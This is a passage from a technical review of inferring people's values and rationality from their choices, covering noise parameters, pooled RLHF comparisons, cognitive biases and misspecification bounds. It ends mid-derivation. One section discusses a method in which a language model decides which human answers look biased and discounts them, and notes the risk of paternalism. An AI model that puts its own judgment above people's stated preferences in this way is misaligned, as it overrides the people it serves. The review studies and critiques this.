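In small grid worlds with five simulated demonstrators, this improved on maximum-entropy IRL by an average of 30.3%, with the largest gains when demonstrators were precise but pursued the wrong reward. It also helped with Atari games, where the researchers combined a trained program's play with recordings of human players. It scored an average of 910 in Space Invaders and 9,336 in Qbert, against 755 and 8,182 for a method that ignored who had produced each demonstration. The Atari scores measure how well the resulting policy plays, and the researchers examined the inferred rewards only in the grid worlds.

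Beliaev and Pedarsani cannot guarantee that their method finds the true reward, because adding something to the shared reward r and subtracting it from every person's deviation ε_i leaves the predicted behaviour unchanged. At the extreme, the shared reward could be zero and each person could have an entirely private one. They discourage this by penalising large deviations. This roughly amounts to assuming that people's deviations cancel out, so if everyone overrates speed by the same amount, the inferred reward will overrate it too.

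A person's β may also vary with the situation, as it did for the person who chose drinks carefully and food in a rush. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) replaces the constant β with a function of the state, β(s), that differs from person to person, and assumes that everyone has the same reward function. Data from one person can't show which factor of the product β(s)R(s) is the reward, but with several people, the reward is the factor they have in common.

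Observing more people solves the problem only if β(s) is restricted, for example to a weighted sum of a few features of the state. If β can take any value in any state, the observer can double every estimated difference in value between foods, halve everyone's β for food, and predict the same choices. Lerner recovered the parameters of simulated agents in a grid world but did not run the planned tests on human data. A review, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026), describes similar proposals for language models, in which β depends on the type of prompt or on the rater's background.

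### Too many noise levels to fit

Fitting a separate β for each judge adds one unknown per judge. In 1948, the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Elizabeth Scott showed that such unknowns can make estimates of shared quantities wrong, no matter how many people take part.

Bonhomme, Jochmans and Weidner (2024), in *A Neyman-Orthogonalization Approach to the Incidental Parameter Problem in Likelihood Models*, restate the original example. Imagine many people each step on the same bathroom scale T times, and an observer wants to estimate the variance σ² of the scale's errors. The observer doesn't know anyone's true weight, so maximum likelihood uses the average of each person's readings instead. That average always lies closer to the readings than the true weight does, so the estimated variance is too low by σ²/T on average. With two readings each, the estimate is about half the true value, and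 adding more people does not correct this. In this example, dividing each person's sum of squared deviations by T − 1 instead of T removes the bias.

With choices, the error can be far worse. Suppose A is worth 1, B is worth 0.8 and C is worth 0, and every judge has a β of 1. Each judge compares A with C once and B with C once, and the observer fits a separate β of zero or more to each judge. A judge who picks both A and B looks perfectly rational, and one who picks C twice looks random, so neither judge's choices help the observer compare A with B. The comparison therefore depends only on the 23% of judges who pick A but not B and the 19% who pick B but not A.

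If A is the better option, the best-fitting β for the judges who picked only B is 0, so their answers are treated as random guesses. The answers of the judges who picked only A are then most probable if B is worth almost nothing compared with A, so the fitted ratio between A and B grows without limit, even though the true ratio is 1.25. Adding judges makes this result more certain. Fitting a single β for everyone would have given the right answer, because the judges in this example are equally noisy.

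The problem becomes smaller as each judge answers more questions. The workers who compared photographs averaged about 61 answers each. In simulations by Shejole and colleagues, models with a β for each worker lost some of their advantage when answers were sparse.

*Estimating grouped data models with a binary dependent variable and fixed effects* (2018) discusses a related model of yes-or-no choices, in which each group has its own baseline tendency to say yes. The analyst can remove these baselines by looking only at how the yeses are distributed within each group, given their total number. This method does not apply directly to β, because the corresponding total for a judge is the combined value of the options they picked, and those values are what the observer is trying to learn. Bonhomme and colleagues offer a more general approach that constructs estimating equations that are less sensitive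 to errors in the nuisance parameters.

### Learning the distribution of noise levels

The observer can avoid fitting individual βs by treating them as draws from a common distribution p(β | φ), where φ stands for a few numbers such as its mean and spread. The likelihood then averages over β separately for each judge:

P(D | R, φ) = ∏_j ∫ P(answers of judge j | R, β) p(β | φ) dβ

The observer estimates R and φ together, and so learns the prior on β from the group. The averaging described earlier fixed that prior in advance. Each new judge adds data but no new parameters to estimate, so the Neyman-Scott problem does not arise as long as the assumed family of distributions contains the true one.

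To learn the distribution, the observer needs more than one answer from each judge. If every judge in the first example answered only once, comparing either A or B with C, the pool would look exactly like a group of judges with a β of 1 who value B at 0.47 and A at 1.08. The observer can distinguish the two if each judge compares A with C twice. In the real pool, 62% would pick A both times, because the careful judges nearly always do. In a group where everyone has a 74.7% chance of picking A, only 56% would. Using a common distribution also assumes that a judge's β is unrelated to which questions they get, so it would not fix the reversed ranking if all the careful judges were asked only about B.

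A related technique, called shrinkage, estimates a parameter for each judge and then pulls it towards the group average:

estimate for judge j = ω_j × (judge j's own estimate) + (1 − ω_j) × (group average)

The weight on judge j's own estimate is ω_j = τ² / (τ² + V_j), where τ² is the true variance between judges and V_j is the sampling variance of judge j's estimate. If τ² = 1 and a judge has given only a few answers, so that V_j = 3, the weight is 25%. If more answers reduce V_j to 0.25, the weight rises to 80%.

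Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, applied this to people who rated chatbot responses from 0 to 100. Each rater had an offset for how high or low their scores generally were, and a slope for how strongly their scores responded to quality as measured by a shared reward model. Among 1,394 people in the PRISM dataset, the typical error in predicting new ratings was 25.5 points with one offset and slope for everyone, 23.7 with a separate fit for each person, and 23.3 with shrinkage. Most of the improvement came from the offsets rather than the slopes, which are the closest equivalent of β, and an improvement appeared even after Raj scrambled the reward model's scores. The adjustment left the order of the responses essentially unchanged for each rater, so it improves predictions of how highly someone will rate a response, but not of which response they will prefer.

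### Pooled comparisons in the training of language models

Developers of language models typically fit one reward model to all their raters' comparisons, without including who gave each answer. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, treat the rater's identity as hidden context, which is anything that affects the answers but is not an input to the reward model. Other examples are the day of the week, the instructions a rater received, and random errors of judgement.

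They prove that if raters compare all pairs of responses equally often, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks the responses by their Borda count. The name comes from a voting rule, and here it means the average probability that a response beats the others. The reason lies in how the fit works. At the best fit, apart from a small correction that keeps the scores finite, the predicted number of wins for each response a equals the observed number:

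Σ_b 1 / (1 + exp(−(û(a) − û(b)))) = Σ_b P(a beats b)

Here û is the fitted score, and the sums run over all other responses b. The left side rises with û(a), so a response with more wins gets a higher score.

The Borda count does not account for how strongly people hold their preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe an assistant for college applicants. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users value the grant information at 1 less than other content and 20% value it at 10 more. On average, users value it at 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 more than other content. But if everyone reports their preference without error, the information loses 80% of its comparisons, and the fitted model learns to leave it out.

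Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. For example, if including the information were worth only 2 more to the low-income users, the comparisons would be identical, but the average would be 0.2 × 2 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.4, so leaving it out would have the higher average utility. Response times can supply some of the missing information, as described earlier.

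If hidden context adds independent random error to the utility of every response, and the errors all come from the same reasonably shaped distribution, the fitted order matches the order of average utilities. The example of a reversed ranking at the start of this section doesn't meet this condition, because the comparisons involving A were noisier than those involving B.

To detect hidden context, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that give each response a distribution of scores instead of a single score. In one version, the model learns a mean μ and a spread σ for each response and predicts that a beats b with probability Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b²)), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. A second version assigns a probability to each of several fixed scores. A wide distribution suggests that the score depends on information the model isn't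 given.

They tested both on a public dataset of conversations with an assistant. In half of the data, raters picked the more helpful response, and in the other half, the less harmful one. The training data did not label which criterion raters had used, but the models' outputs still reflected the conflict between the two. In the first version, the responses themselves accounted for 89% of the variation in scores when the model was trained on only the helpfulness data, 77% with only the harmlessness data, and 53% with both.

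The researchers then gave the reward models pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. Each pair contained a safe response and a harmful one. The cautious versions judged each response by the bottom 1% of its score distribution instead of its mean.

| Reward model | Training data | Prefers the harmful response | Correct about helpfulness |
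|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and spread, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Fixed scores | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Fixed scores, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Learning a distribution did not help by itself. When responses were compared by their mean scores, both new models preferred the harmful response more often than the standard model did. The improvement came from the cautious rule of comparing responses by their worst scores, which suits cases where a response is helpful but dangerous. That rule would not help with the grant information, which most users mildly dislike, because it would rate that information even lower.

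### What the fit depends on

A Bradley-Terry fit to data that break its assumptions also depends on which comparisons the observer collected. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that, with unlimited data, the fit minimises the Kullback-Leibler divergence described in the last section, averaged over pairs and weighted by how often each pair appears. If some set of scores matches every probability, these frequencies don't affect the result, as long as the comparisons connect all the options. Otherwise, the fit favours accuracy on common pairs over accuracy on rare ones.

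The pool of careful and random judges from the start of this section shows how much this can matter. The true values are still 1 for A, 0.2 for B and 0 for C, and only the choice of pairs changes.

| Pairs the judges compare, equally often | Fitted B | Fitted A | Ratio | Recommended choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–C and B–C | 0.47 | 1.08 | 2.3 | B for certain |
| A–B and B–C | 0.47 | 1.52 | 3.2 | B for certain |
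| All three | 0.35 | 1.25 | 3.6 | 30% chance of A |
| A–B and A–C | 0.03 | 1.08 | 36 | 30% chance of A |

The judges and their values are the same in every row, and the true ratio is 5, but the estimated ratio ranges from 2.3 to 36. A developer could therefore change the learned values by changing which responses raters see, even if no one's preferences changed.

A perfect fit doesn't prove that the scores measure values either. Pukdee and colleagues show that the Bradley-Terry model fits exactly whenever the winning and losing responses to a prompt come from two independent sources. For example, a developer might take all the winners from a strong language model and all the losers from a weak one. The fitted score of a response is then the logarithm of the ratio of the strong model's probability of producing it to the weak model's, regardless of what people would think of the response.

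### Lowering β for answers that look biased

The methods above learn a judge's reliability from how well their answers agree with those of other judges. They fail if most judges make the same mistake. Horter and colleagues instead ask a language model whether each answer looks like the product of a cognitive bias, and lower β for the answers that do:

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

D is the language model's estimate, from 0 to 1, that a bias influenced the answer. β is one half when D equals the threshold θ, and k sets how sharply β falls as D rises. With θ = 0.5 and k = 10, for example, an answer with D = 0.1 gets a β of 0.98 and one with D = 0.9 gets a β of 0.02. At the start of training, when the model gives every answer a probability of 50%, three biased answers would then contribute a combined gradient of about 3 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.03 to the rewards, and one unbiased answer would contribute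 about 0.98 × 0.5 = 0.49.

The score applies to the answer rather than the question. One example is the Linda problem, in which people read about a politically active woman and tend to judge her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This cannot be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Someone who avoids the mistake keeps a high β, even though the question tends to mislead people.

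Horter and colleagues used two collections of questions designed to provoke such biases, one with 205 questions and one with about 29,000. They turned each question into a choice between the correct answer and a typical biased one. They simulated the human raters by marking the biased answer as preferred three times out of four. They then trained a reward model on these preferences and used it to train a language model.

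On the larger collection, the resulting model gave the correct answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% before training. When β was fixed at 1, training on the same preferences reduced accuracy to 1.8%, and other fixed values or random ones did no better. This is expected, because a fixed β only rescales the rewards and most of the answers were biased. On the smaller collection, the method reached 49.2%, compared with 9% to 10% for fixed and random values. With only 21 test questions, its advantage over the untrained model was not statistically significant.

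The method depends heavily on how well the language model that judges the answers recognises bias. For the 21 types of bias that the model recognised more than 85% of the time, accuracy was over 80 percentage points higher than with a fixed β. For the four types where it did little better than guessing, accuracy was at most one point higher. The researchers also used 20 labelled examples of each type to correct judgements that were systematically reversed, and tuned k and θ on questions with known answers.

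With values, there may be no known answers to tune on. Someone who takes £50 today over £60 next month may be short-sighted, or may need the money now. If the language model labels the choice as a bias, the person's answer loses most of its influence, and the reward model learns something closer to the language model's assessment of what the person should want. In the experiments, the simulated raters favoured the wrong answer by three to one, so the correct result depended on the language model's assessments.

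Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism, but say they reinterpret people's answers only where long-established psychological experiments show that people choose less rationally. Those experiments can show that people often make a certain kind of mistake, but the method still relies on the language model to judge whether a particular person made it. Language models also pick up human biases in training, as the researchers point out, so the model may make the same mistakes it is supposed to find.

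## Systematic errors treated as random noise

Random errors even out over a long record, because a person who errs at random still picks the better option more often than not, but systematic errors don't even out because they all lean in the same direction. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging and never notices a cheaper pack with more peanuts. An observer who assumes the shopper saw both packs will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

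Averaging over β does not prevent this. Suppose the shopper would value the plain pack at 1 more than the flashy one, but buys the flashy one ten times in a row. The observer compares the truth with its reverse, that the flashy pack is worth 1 more, and starts with β = 0.5, 1, 2 and 5 equally probable, as in the earlier tea example. The average likelihoods favour the reverse by more than 20,000 to 1. Every positive β makes the better option more probable, so no average over such values can explain why someone always buys the worse pack. The observer also concludes that the shopper is reliable, since β = 5 now has a probability of 74% if the flashy pack is assumed to be better.

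In simulated grid worlds, Freedman and colleagues found that wrong assumptions about a person's options usually left the best plan unchanged but occasionally did great damage. In one test, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, because the word "goal" suggests a place to stop. The observer assumed that the person had also considered and rejected a route that avoided the lava but never reached the goal, so the rewards it inferred were badly wrong.

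*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) applies the same distinction to people who rate chatbot replies. According to the paper, neural networks tolerate a good deal of random error in their training labels. But if raters' state pushes their answers in one direction, a reward model will probably learn the shift as if it were a preference.

### Nine days of procrastination

Steinhardt and Evans show with an example that a bias missing from the model can also look like indifference at first and like noise later. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Each day she either relaxes, which has utility 0, or does the work, which has utility −1 and later brings a reward R. The reward shrinks slightly with each day of delay and is unavailable after the ninth day. Alice relaxes for eight days and does the work on the ninth.

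Steinhardt and Evans compared two observers that inferred R and β jointly. One assumed that Alice was rational apart from random noise. The other allowed that she might discount hyperbolically, by a factor of 1/(1 + kt) over t days, like the gym-goer in the earlier example. After six days, the observer that left out discounting was very confident that R was below 1, meaning that the task was not worth the effort to Alice. When she finished it on the last day, this observer's average estimate of R jumped back to slightly above its value before day 1. The observer that allowed for discounting never became confident that Alice didn't care.

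A simplified version with a few candidate values shows why. R is either 0.5 (Alice doesn't care enough to do the work) or 2.5 (she does), and β is either 0 (she chooses at random) or 50 (she almost never errs), with all combinations equally probable. The reward arrives the day after the work, and each day of delay lowers it by 0.02. The observer who allows for discounting gives equal prior probability to no discounting and to k = 1.

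| Latest observation | Probability that Alice cares, discounting left out | Probability that Alice cares, discounting allowed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| Relaxes on day 1 | 34% | 43% |
| Relaxes on day 2 | 21% | 38% |
| Relaxes on day 3 | 11% | 35% |
| Relaxes on day 4 | 6% | 33% |
| Relaxes on day 5 | 3% | 32% |
| Relaxes on day 6 | 1.6% | 32% |
| Relaxes on day 7 | 0.8% | 31% |
| Relaxes on day 8 | 0.4% | 31% |
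| Works on day 9 | 50.3% | 99.6% |

Without discounting, a reliable person who cares about the task has a small but constant reason to start today, so the probability that they would relax for eight days and then work is only about 0.003%. A reliable person who doesn't care would almost certainly relax for all eight days, so this explanation becomes more probable each day Alice relaxes. But that person would almost never work on day 9. Once Alice does, the best remaining explanation is that she chooses by coin toss, which produces this exact sequence with probability 1 in 512. The observer is now 99.3% sure that β is 0. Since a coin-tosser's choices contain no information about R, the probability that Alice cares returns almost exactly to its prior value.

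If Alice discounts with k = 1 and cares about the task, working on day 1 is worth −1 + 2.5/2 = 0.25 to her, and working on day 2 is worth −1/2 + 2.48/3 ≈ 0.33. So she relaxes and plans to work the next day. She makes the same comparison each day and keeps putting the work off until day 9, when the alternative is to lose the reward. A person like this produces Alice's record about 90% of the time, so eight days of relaxing are no evidence against this explanation. The probability that Alice cares never falls below 31%.

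More data of the same kind would not help the observer who leaves out discounting. If Alice finished ten papers in a row on the last possible day, this observer would still find coin-tossing the best explanation and put the probability that she cares at 50%. Coin-tossing fits poorly, since a coin-tosser would have written about half of the papers on the first day and Alice wrote none that early. But the observer's other candidates fit even worse, and none of the candidates puts off work that they care about.

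A model can also predict behaviour very well while getting the person's values wrong. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does a boring job for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. An observer who thinks this person enjoys boring jobs predicts 99% of their actions correctly, while one who understands the goal but is slightly wrong about how the job leads to it may well predict less accurately.

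### Inferring the bias together with the values

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman had already built an observer that allows for such biases. It jointly infers utilities, beliefs, β and discounting. It also distinguishes naive discounters, like Alice, who expect to stick to today's plan, from sophisticated ones, who foresee that they will give in to temptation later and plan around it.

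In their main example, a person walks through a small town to find lunch, and the shortest route to a vegetarian café passes a doughnut shop. Suppose a doughnut gives 6 on arrival and −4 a step later, for a total of 2, and the café gives nothing on arrival and 4 a step later. With k = 1, a naive person who starts eight steps from the doughnut shop and ten from the café values the doughnut at 0.27 and the café meal at 0.33, so they set off for the café. At the shop door, the doughnut is worth 4 and the café meal, two steps further on, is worth 1, so they go in. A sophisticated person with the same values takes a longer route that avoids the doughnut shop.

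An observer who sees someone head for the café and end up with a doughnut can conclude that either β is very low or the person is naive. If the person is naive, the café must be worth more to them than the doughnut, or they would not have set off for it. But it can't be worth much more, or they would have resisted the doughnut.

False beliefs can also explain behaviour. If the longer route also passes a noodle shop, the person may have wanted noodles without knowing the shop was closed. Steinhardt and Evans give a similar case in which someone walks to a café that has already closed, and an observer who assumes full knowledge infers that they wanted a walk. People who take a drug that doesn't work may believe that it does, may have picked up the wrong pill, or may want its side effects.

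In one example, the observer sees a person eat lunch twice at a doughnut shop and once at the café, and infers a 59% probability that the person prefers the café. The person took the longer route to the café, which suggests that they avoid temptation when they can. An observer who doesn't account for time inconsistency infers that the person prefers doughnuts and has to explain the café lunch as noise.

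Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman then asked people to judge the same walks. In one experiment, 120 people who had already seen the walker choose the café twice rated possible explanations, and they rated giving in to temptation or avoiding it highest. In another, 71 people without this background wrote their own explanations, and mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation, as the model predicted. In the third, 50 people saw the three lunches, and 27 of them (54%) inferred a preference for the café. This result is compatible with an even split, but it suggests that people don't simply count choices.

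These experiments test whether the observer reasons as people do. They can't show whether it is right about someone's values, because the walkers were fictional and had no actual preferences to check against. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* lists finding an alternative to human judgement as a priority for further work.

Sophisticated discounting can also be impossible to detect from behaviour. Hyndman and Bisin (2021) model a person who has a single task to complete and waits for a moment when the effort is low. Without a deadline, a naive discounter never does the task, while a sophisticated one behaves exactly like a consistent person who gets a smaller reward for finishing. An observer who assumes consistency would therefore fit the sophisticated discounter's behaviour perfectly but underestimate how much they value finishing. *From Observation to Intervention*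 (2026) describes a similar equivalence between a biased user of an AI system and an unbiased user in a rescaled environment.

Other researchers have modelled limited planning instead of noise. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) assume each person can think for only a limited time, and infer that limit jointly with the person's goals.

### How much harm a missing bias does

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured the harm for a whole range of biases. They started from the Bellman equation, in which the value V of a state is the Q of the best action there:

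V(s) = max_a Σ_s′ P(s′ | s,a) × [R(s,a,s′) + γV(s′)]

Here s′ is the next state and P(s′ | s,a) is the probability of reaching it. A rational person plans with this equation. Chan and colleagues modelled biased people by changing one part of it at a time.

| Bias | Part changed | How the biased person plans |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann noise | The maximum | Averages over actions, with more weight on better ones |
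| Illusion of control | P | Raises each probability to the power n and rescales; with n = 2, an 80% chance becomes 94% |
| Optimism or pessimism | P | Overestimates the probability of good outcomes, or of bad ones |
| Loss aversion | R | Compresses large gains and losses, and multiplies losses by c |
| Extremal bias | The sum of R and γV | Attends mainly to the most intense reward along the way |
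| Short-sightedness | γ, or the number of steps planned | Ignores or heavily discounts distant rewards |
| Hyperbolic discounting | The discounting | Discounts steeply at first and less steeply later |

Chan and colleagues tested these biases in 20 randomly generated decision problems, each with ten states and two actions. Three of the states gave a reward, each with four possible values, so there were 4³ = 64 possible reward functions. The observer saw 3, 15 or 30 actions and computed the exact posterior. Its score was the log loss, −ln of the probability it gave to the true reward function. An observer who gives all 64 functions equal probability scores ln 64 ≈ 4.2. An observer confident in the wrong function can do much worse, scoring 6.9 if it gives the true one a probability of 0.1%.

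When the observer assumed the person was Boltzmann-rational with β = 10 but the person had some other bias, the log loss was sometimes higher than if the observer had ignored the behaviour and kept the prior. In a grid world, for instance, a short-sighted person walks to a small nearby reward because a larger one lies beyond the few steps they plan ahead. The observer takes this as evidence that the distant reward can't be much larger.

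Part of this harm may come from overconfidence, because Chan and colleagues fixed β at the high value of 10 instead of fitting it or averaging over it. Fitting β might have helped with short-sighted people, as it did in Ghosal and colleagues' experiments. In Alice's case, the observer does average over β, and it avoids lasting confidence in the wrong answer but learns almost nothing.

The observer did not need to know the bias exactly. Assuming the right type of bias with the wrong strength often led to much better inferences than assuming Boltzmann rationality. Assuming a slightly wrong type also led to better inferences when the person planned only a few steps ahead and the observer assumed steep discounting, or the reverse.

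### When a known bias reveals more

Chan and colleagues also compared biased people with perfectly rational ones when the observer had the correct model of each. Given enough data, every type of bias except loss aversion, at some strength, made a person's behaviour reveal more about their values than rational behaviour did. With 30 actions, strong optimism was the most informative, followed by a tendency to underestimate one's control over events, then Boltzmann noise with β = 10.

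A rational person often does the same thing under many different reward functions. In one grid world, a rational person went around a hole to a reward of 4, whether a nearer reward was worth 1 or nothing. A short-sighted person went for the nearer reward if it was worth 1, and so revealed its value. Chan and colleagues prove that in some decision problems, rational behaviour reveals nothing about the reward function, while Boltzmann-rational behaviour reveals it completely to an observer who knows every probability in the person's policy.

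They found the same effect in a driving simulator with four possible reward functions. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic in much the same way under all four, and the log loss was 1.383, almost the same as the ln 4 ≈ 1.386 from guessing uniformly. A driver who planned only three steps ahead left the road to overtake if they valued speed highly enough, and merged otherwise. The log loss fell to 0.690, which corresponds to giving the true reward function a probability of about 50% instead of 25%.

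Habits can be informative for the same reason. *GRAIL* (2026) describes an agent that could reach each of two goals by several equally short routes but always took its favourite ones. An observer who had learned these habits from earlier trips to known goals could tell which goal the agent was heading for, even when an observer who assumed only that the agent was efficient could not.

These comparisons favour the biased person because Chan and colleagues picked the most informative strength of each bias and told the observer exactly what it was. An approximately correct model is enough to beat the Boltzmann default, but they say that benefiting from someone's irrationality requires a precise one.

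### How close the model has to be

No model of a person is exactly right, so it matters whether a small error in the model can cause a large error in the inferred rewards. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that it can, and gives conditions that rule this out. The paper measures the model's error by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the person's actual choice probabilities and the assumed ones.

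Hong and colleagues prove that when actions vary continuously, for any record of behaviour and any assumed model, there is a person whose behaviour is as close to the model as we like and whose true values are very far from the inferred ones. For example, an observer might model how people set the volume on a stereo with a dial that runs from 0 to 1. The model is nearly right, except that people who like quiet music are a billion times more likely than it predicts to choose a setting within a certain range near the loud end, one trillionth of the dial wide. Because the range is so narrow, they land in it less than once in a thousand times, and their behaviour's divergence from the model is at most about 0.02. But if the observer's only data point falls in that range, the observer will infer that the person likes loud music.

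They construct this person by putting the oddities at exactly the actions in the record. They consider this unlikely to happen in practice, and their positive result rules it out by assuming that choice probabilities are strongly log-concave in the reward parameters. Suppose a single number θ describes the person's values. The logarithm of each action's probability, plotted against θ, must then bend downwards everywhere at a rate of at least c. Such a curve can have only one peak, so once raising θ starts to make an action less probable, raising it further can't make the action more probable again.

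Under this assumption, the expected squared distance between the true value θ* and the inferred value θ̃ is at most 2D/c, where D is the divergence between the person and the model at the true reward. The published proof drops a term on the grounds that it is a divergence and so can't be negative, but the term is not in fact a divergence. With unlimited data, the same bound follows from a shorter argument:

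1. Let L(θ) be the average log-probability that the observer's model gives to the person's choices if the reward parameter is θ. The observer picks the θ̃ with the highest L.
2. No model can predict the choices better on average than the person's own choice probabilities do. At θ*, the observer's model falls short of this limit by exactly D, so L(θ̃) is higher than L(θ*) by at most D.
3. Because L bends downwards at a rate of at least c, it falls by at least (c/2) × (θ̃ − θ*)² between its peak at θ̃ and θ*.
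4. This drop can't exceed D, so (θ̃ − θ*)² ≤ 2D/c.

For example, suppose tea is worth 1 more than coffee and the observer assumes β = 1, which implies that the person picks tea 73.1% of the time. A slight habit of ordering coffee lowers the actual rate to 70%, so the divergence is 0.0024. If the observer considers only differences between −2 and 2, c is 0.105, and the error can be at most √(2 × 0.0024 / 0.105) ≈ 0.21. The observer infers a difference of ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85, so the actual error is 0.15. Because the bound applies to the squared distance, halving the largest possible error requires cutting the divergence to a quarter.

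Hong and colleagues also bound D for particular biases. For short-sightedness, the bound is proportional to the gap between the person's discount factor and the assumed one, so the error disappears as the gap closes. But the bound is too large to be of practical use. With four actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.9, D is at most 320, while a divergence of 0.5 is already large for a choice between two drinks.

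#### Tests of the bound

The experiments were more encouraging than the bounds. In three small grid worlds, a simulated person could stop at a waypoint worth 1 or take a longer and more dangerous path to a goal worth 3, and the observer had to infer the value of the goal. The person was either short-sighted or underestimated the risk of slipping. In the game Lunar Lander, the observer had to infer the position of the landing pad from the flight of a pilot who misjudged the engines or had not finished training. In all the tests, small divergences were accompanied by small errors in the inferred reward.

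Ten people then played Lunar Lander, and many crashed because they did not allow properly for gravity. The researchers trained a program to imitate the ten players' pooled flights and treated the program as the true person. They moved the observer's model step by step from a near-perfect pilot to this imitation, and the error in the inferred position fell steadily. The test was favourable because every step moved the model directly towards the truth and the reward function was described by a single number.

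#### How the results fit together

Hong and colleagues' bound is compatible with the failures that Chan and colleagues found. A strongly short-sighted or optimistic person behaves very differently from a Boltzmann-rational one, so D is large and the bound allows large errors. Assuming the right type of bias, even with the wrong strength, usually brings the predictions closer to the person's behaviour, which lowers D. This would explain why a roughly correct model of a bias was often good enough.

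The bound can also be unhelpful when D is small, because c may be small too. In the example of the boring job, liking the job and working towards the goal lead to the same predictions on 99 days out of 100. L is therefore nearly flat between the two explanations, and a tiny error in the model can change which one fits better. In Skalse and Abate's café example, a bonus of 900 and a penalty of 1,000 cancel out, so L is completely flat, c is 0 and there is no bound. Hong and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the data determine a single reward function.

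Log-concavity can also fail in simple settings. In a grid world by Hong and colleagues, going up is the best move when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. If an observer sees the person go up, θ could be in either range, and a small error in the observer's model of the person can change which range the observer infers.

Collecting more demonstrations does not remove an error in the observer's model of a person's behaviour. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a person who behaves as the observer's model predicts for a reward function close to, but different from, their true one. With more data, the observer's estimate converges on that nearby function rather than the true one.

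### People who are still learning what they like

Inexperience causes systematic errors that fade with time. A newcomer to a café may order coffee for a week before discovering that the tea is better, and an observer who treats every order as equally well informed will underestimate how much the newcomer likes tea.

Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, simulated people who learned from experience in a grid world with 25 possible reward functions, so the true one had a prior probability of 4%. When the observer assumed that the person followed a fixed policy, the true function's probability was still barely above 4% after 181 trips. The earliest trips were the most misleading, which supports the common practice of letting people try a task before recording them. Inference suffered similarly when the observer treated an experienced person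 as a learner. But the observer did not need to know exactly how the person learned. For one simulated learner, the true function reached a probability of at least 20% under most of the settings the observer could assume.

People who are still learning can also reveal preferences that can't be inferred from experienced people's behaviour. In Giles and Chan's simplest example, a person chooses between two actions that lead to an apple or a banana. If both actions give each fruit half the time, someone who knows this has no reason to prefer either action, so their choices reveal nothing about which fruit they prefer. A beginner who gets an apple probably prefers apples if they repeat the action, and bananas if they switch. In the grid world, learners were more informative than experienced people when β was 2, but less informative when it was 10.

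In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) derived general guarantees for an observer watching a learner. They first assume only that the learner's average shortfall per choice, compared with always making the best choice, shrinks towards zero in the long run (the "no-regret" condition). The observer can then identify the best option. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, an observer who always predicts that the learner's latest choice is the best one has a total shortfall at most 1 greater than the learner's.

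No method can guarantee an accurate estimate of the other options' values. Someone who orders tea every day from the start has no regret, whether tea is the only drink they like or they like all the drinks equally. Their orders are the same in both cases, so the observer must be badly wrong about the other drinks in at least one of them.

The observer can infer more if the learner is Boltzmann-rational about their current estimates and these estimates approach the true values quickly enough. The observer counts how often the learner has chosen each option and converts the frequencies into values with the usual formula. Suppose a newcomer picks tea half the time for 20 mornings and 80% of the time after that, with β = 1. After 100 mornings, the overall rate is 74%, which implies that tea is worth 1.05 more than coffee. After 1,000 mornings, it is 79.4%, which implies 1.35, close to the true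 1.39. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the average error also shrinks in this way for sequences of choices, as long as the learner keeps returning to the states in question and doesn't choose any option too rarely.

The method requires the observer to know β, because the formula divides by it. The guarantee also holds only after the learner has tried every option at least once, so it is of little use when the learner is a film viewer with thousands of titles to choose from.

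## Whether behaviour alone can separate values from irrationality

Someone who prefers tea by 1 and has a β of 1 picks tea 73% of the time. So does someone who prefers coffee by 1 and has a β of −1, because only the product βR enters the formula. The second person usually picks the drink they like less. A situation can easily produce this pattern, even though it sounds absurd as a character trait. For example, a hotel guest who has mixed up the labels on two flasks will keep pouring the drink they meant to avoid.

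### The sign of β

Averaging over β does not resolve the ambiguity if the observer's prior treats positive and negative values alike. Suppose p(β) = p(−β), and the prior on β does not depend on R. The likelihood P(D | −R, β) equals P(D | R, −β), since both depend on the same product. The marginal likelihood of the reversed reward function is therefore

P(D | −R) = ∫ P(D | −R, β) p(β) dβ = ∫ P(D | R, −β) p(β) dβ

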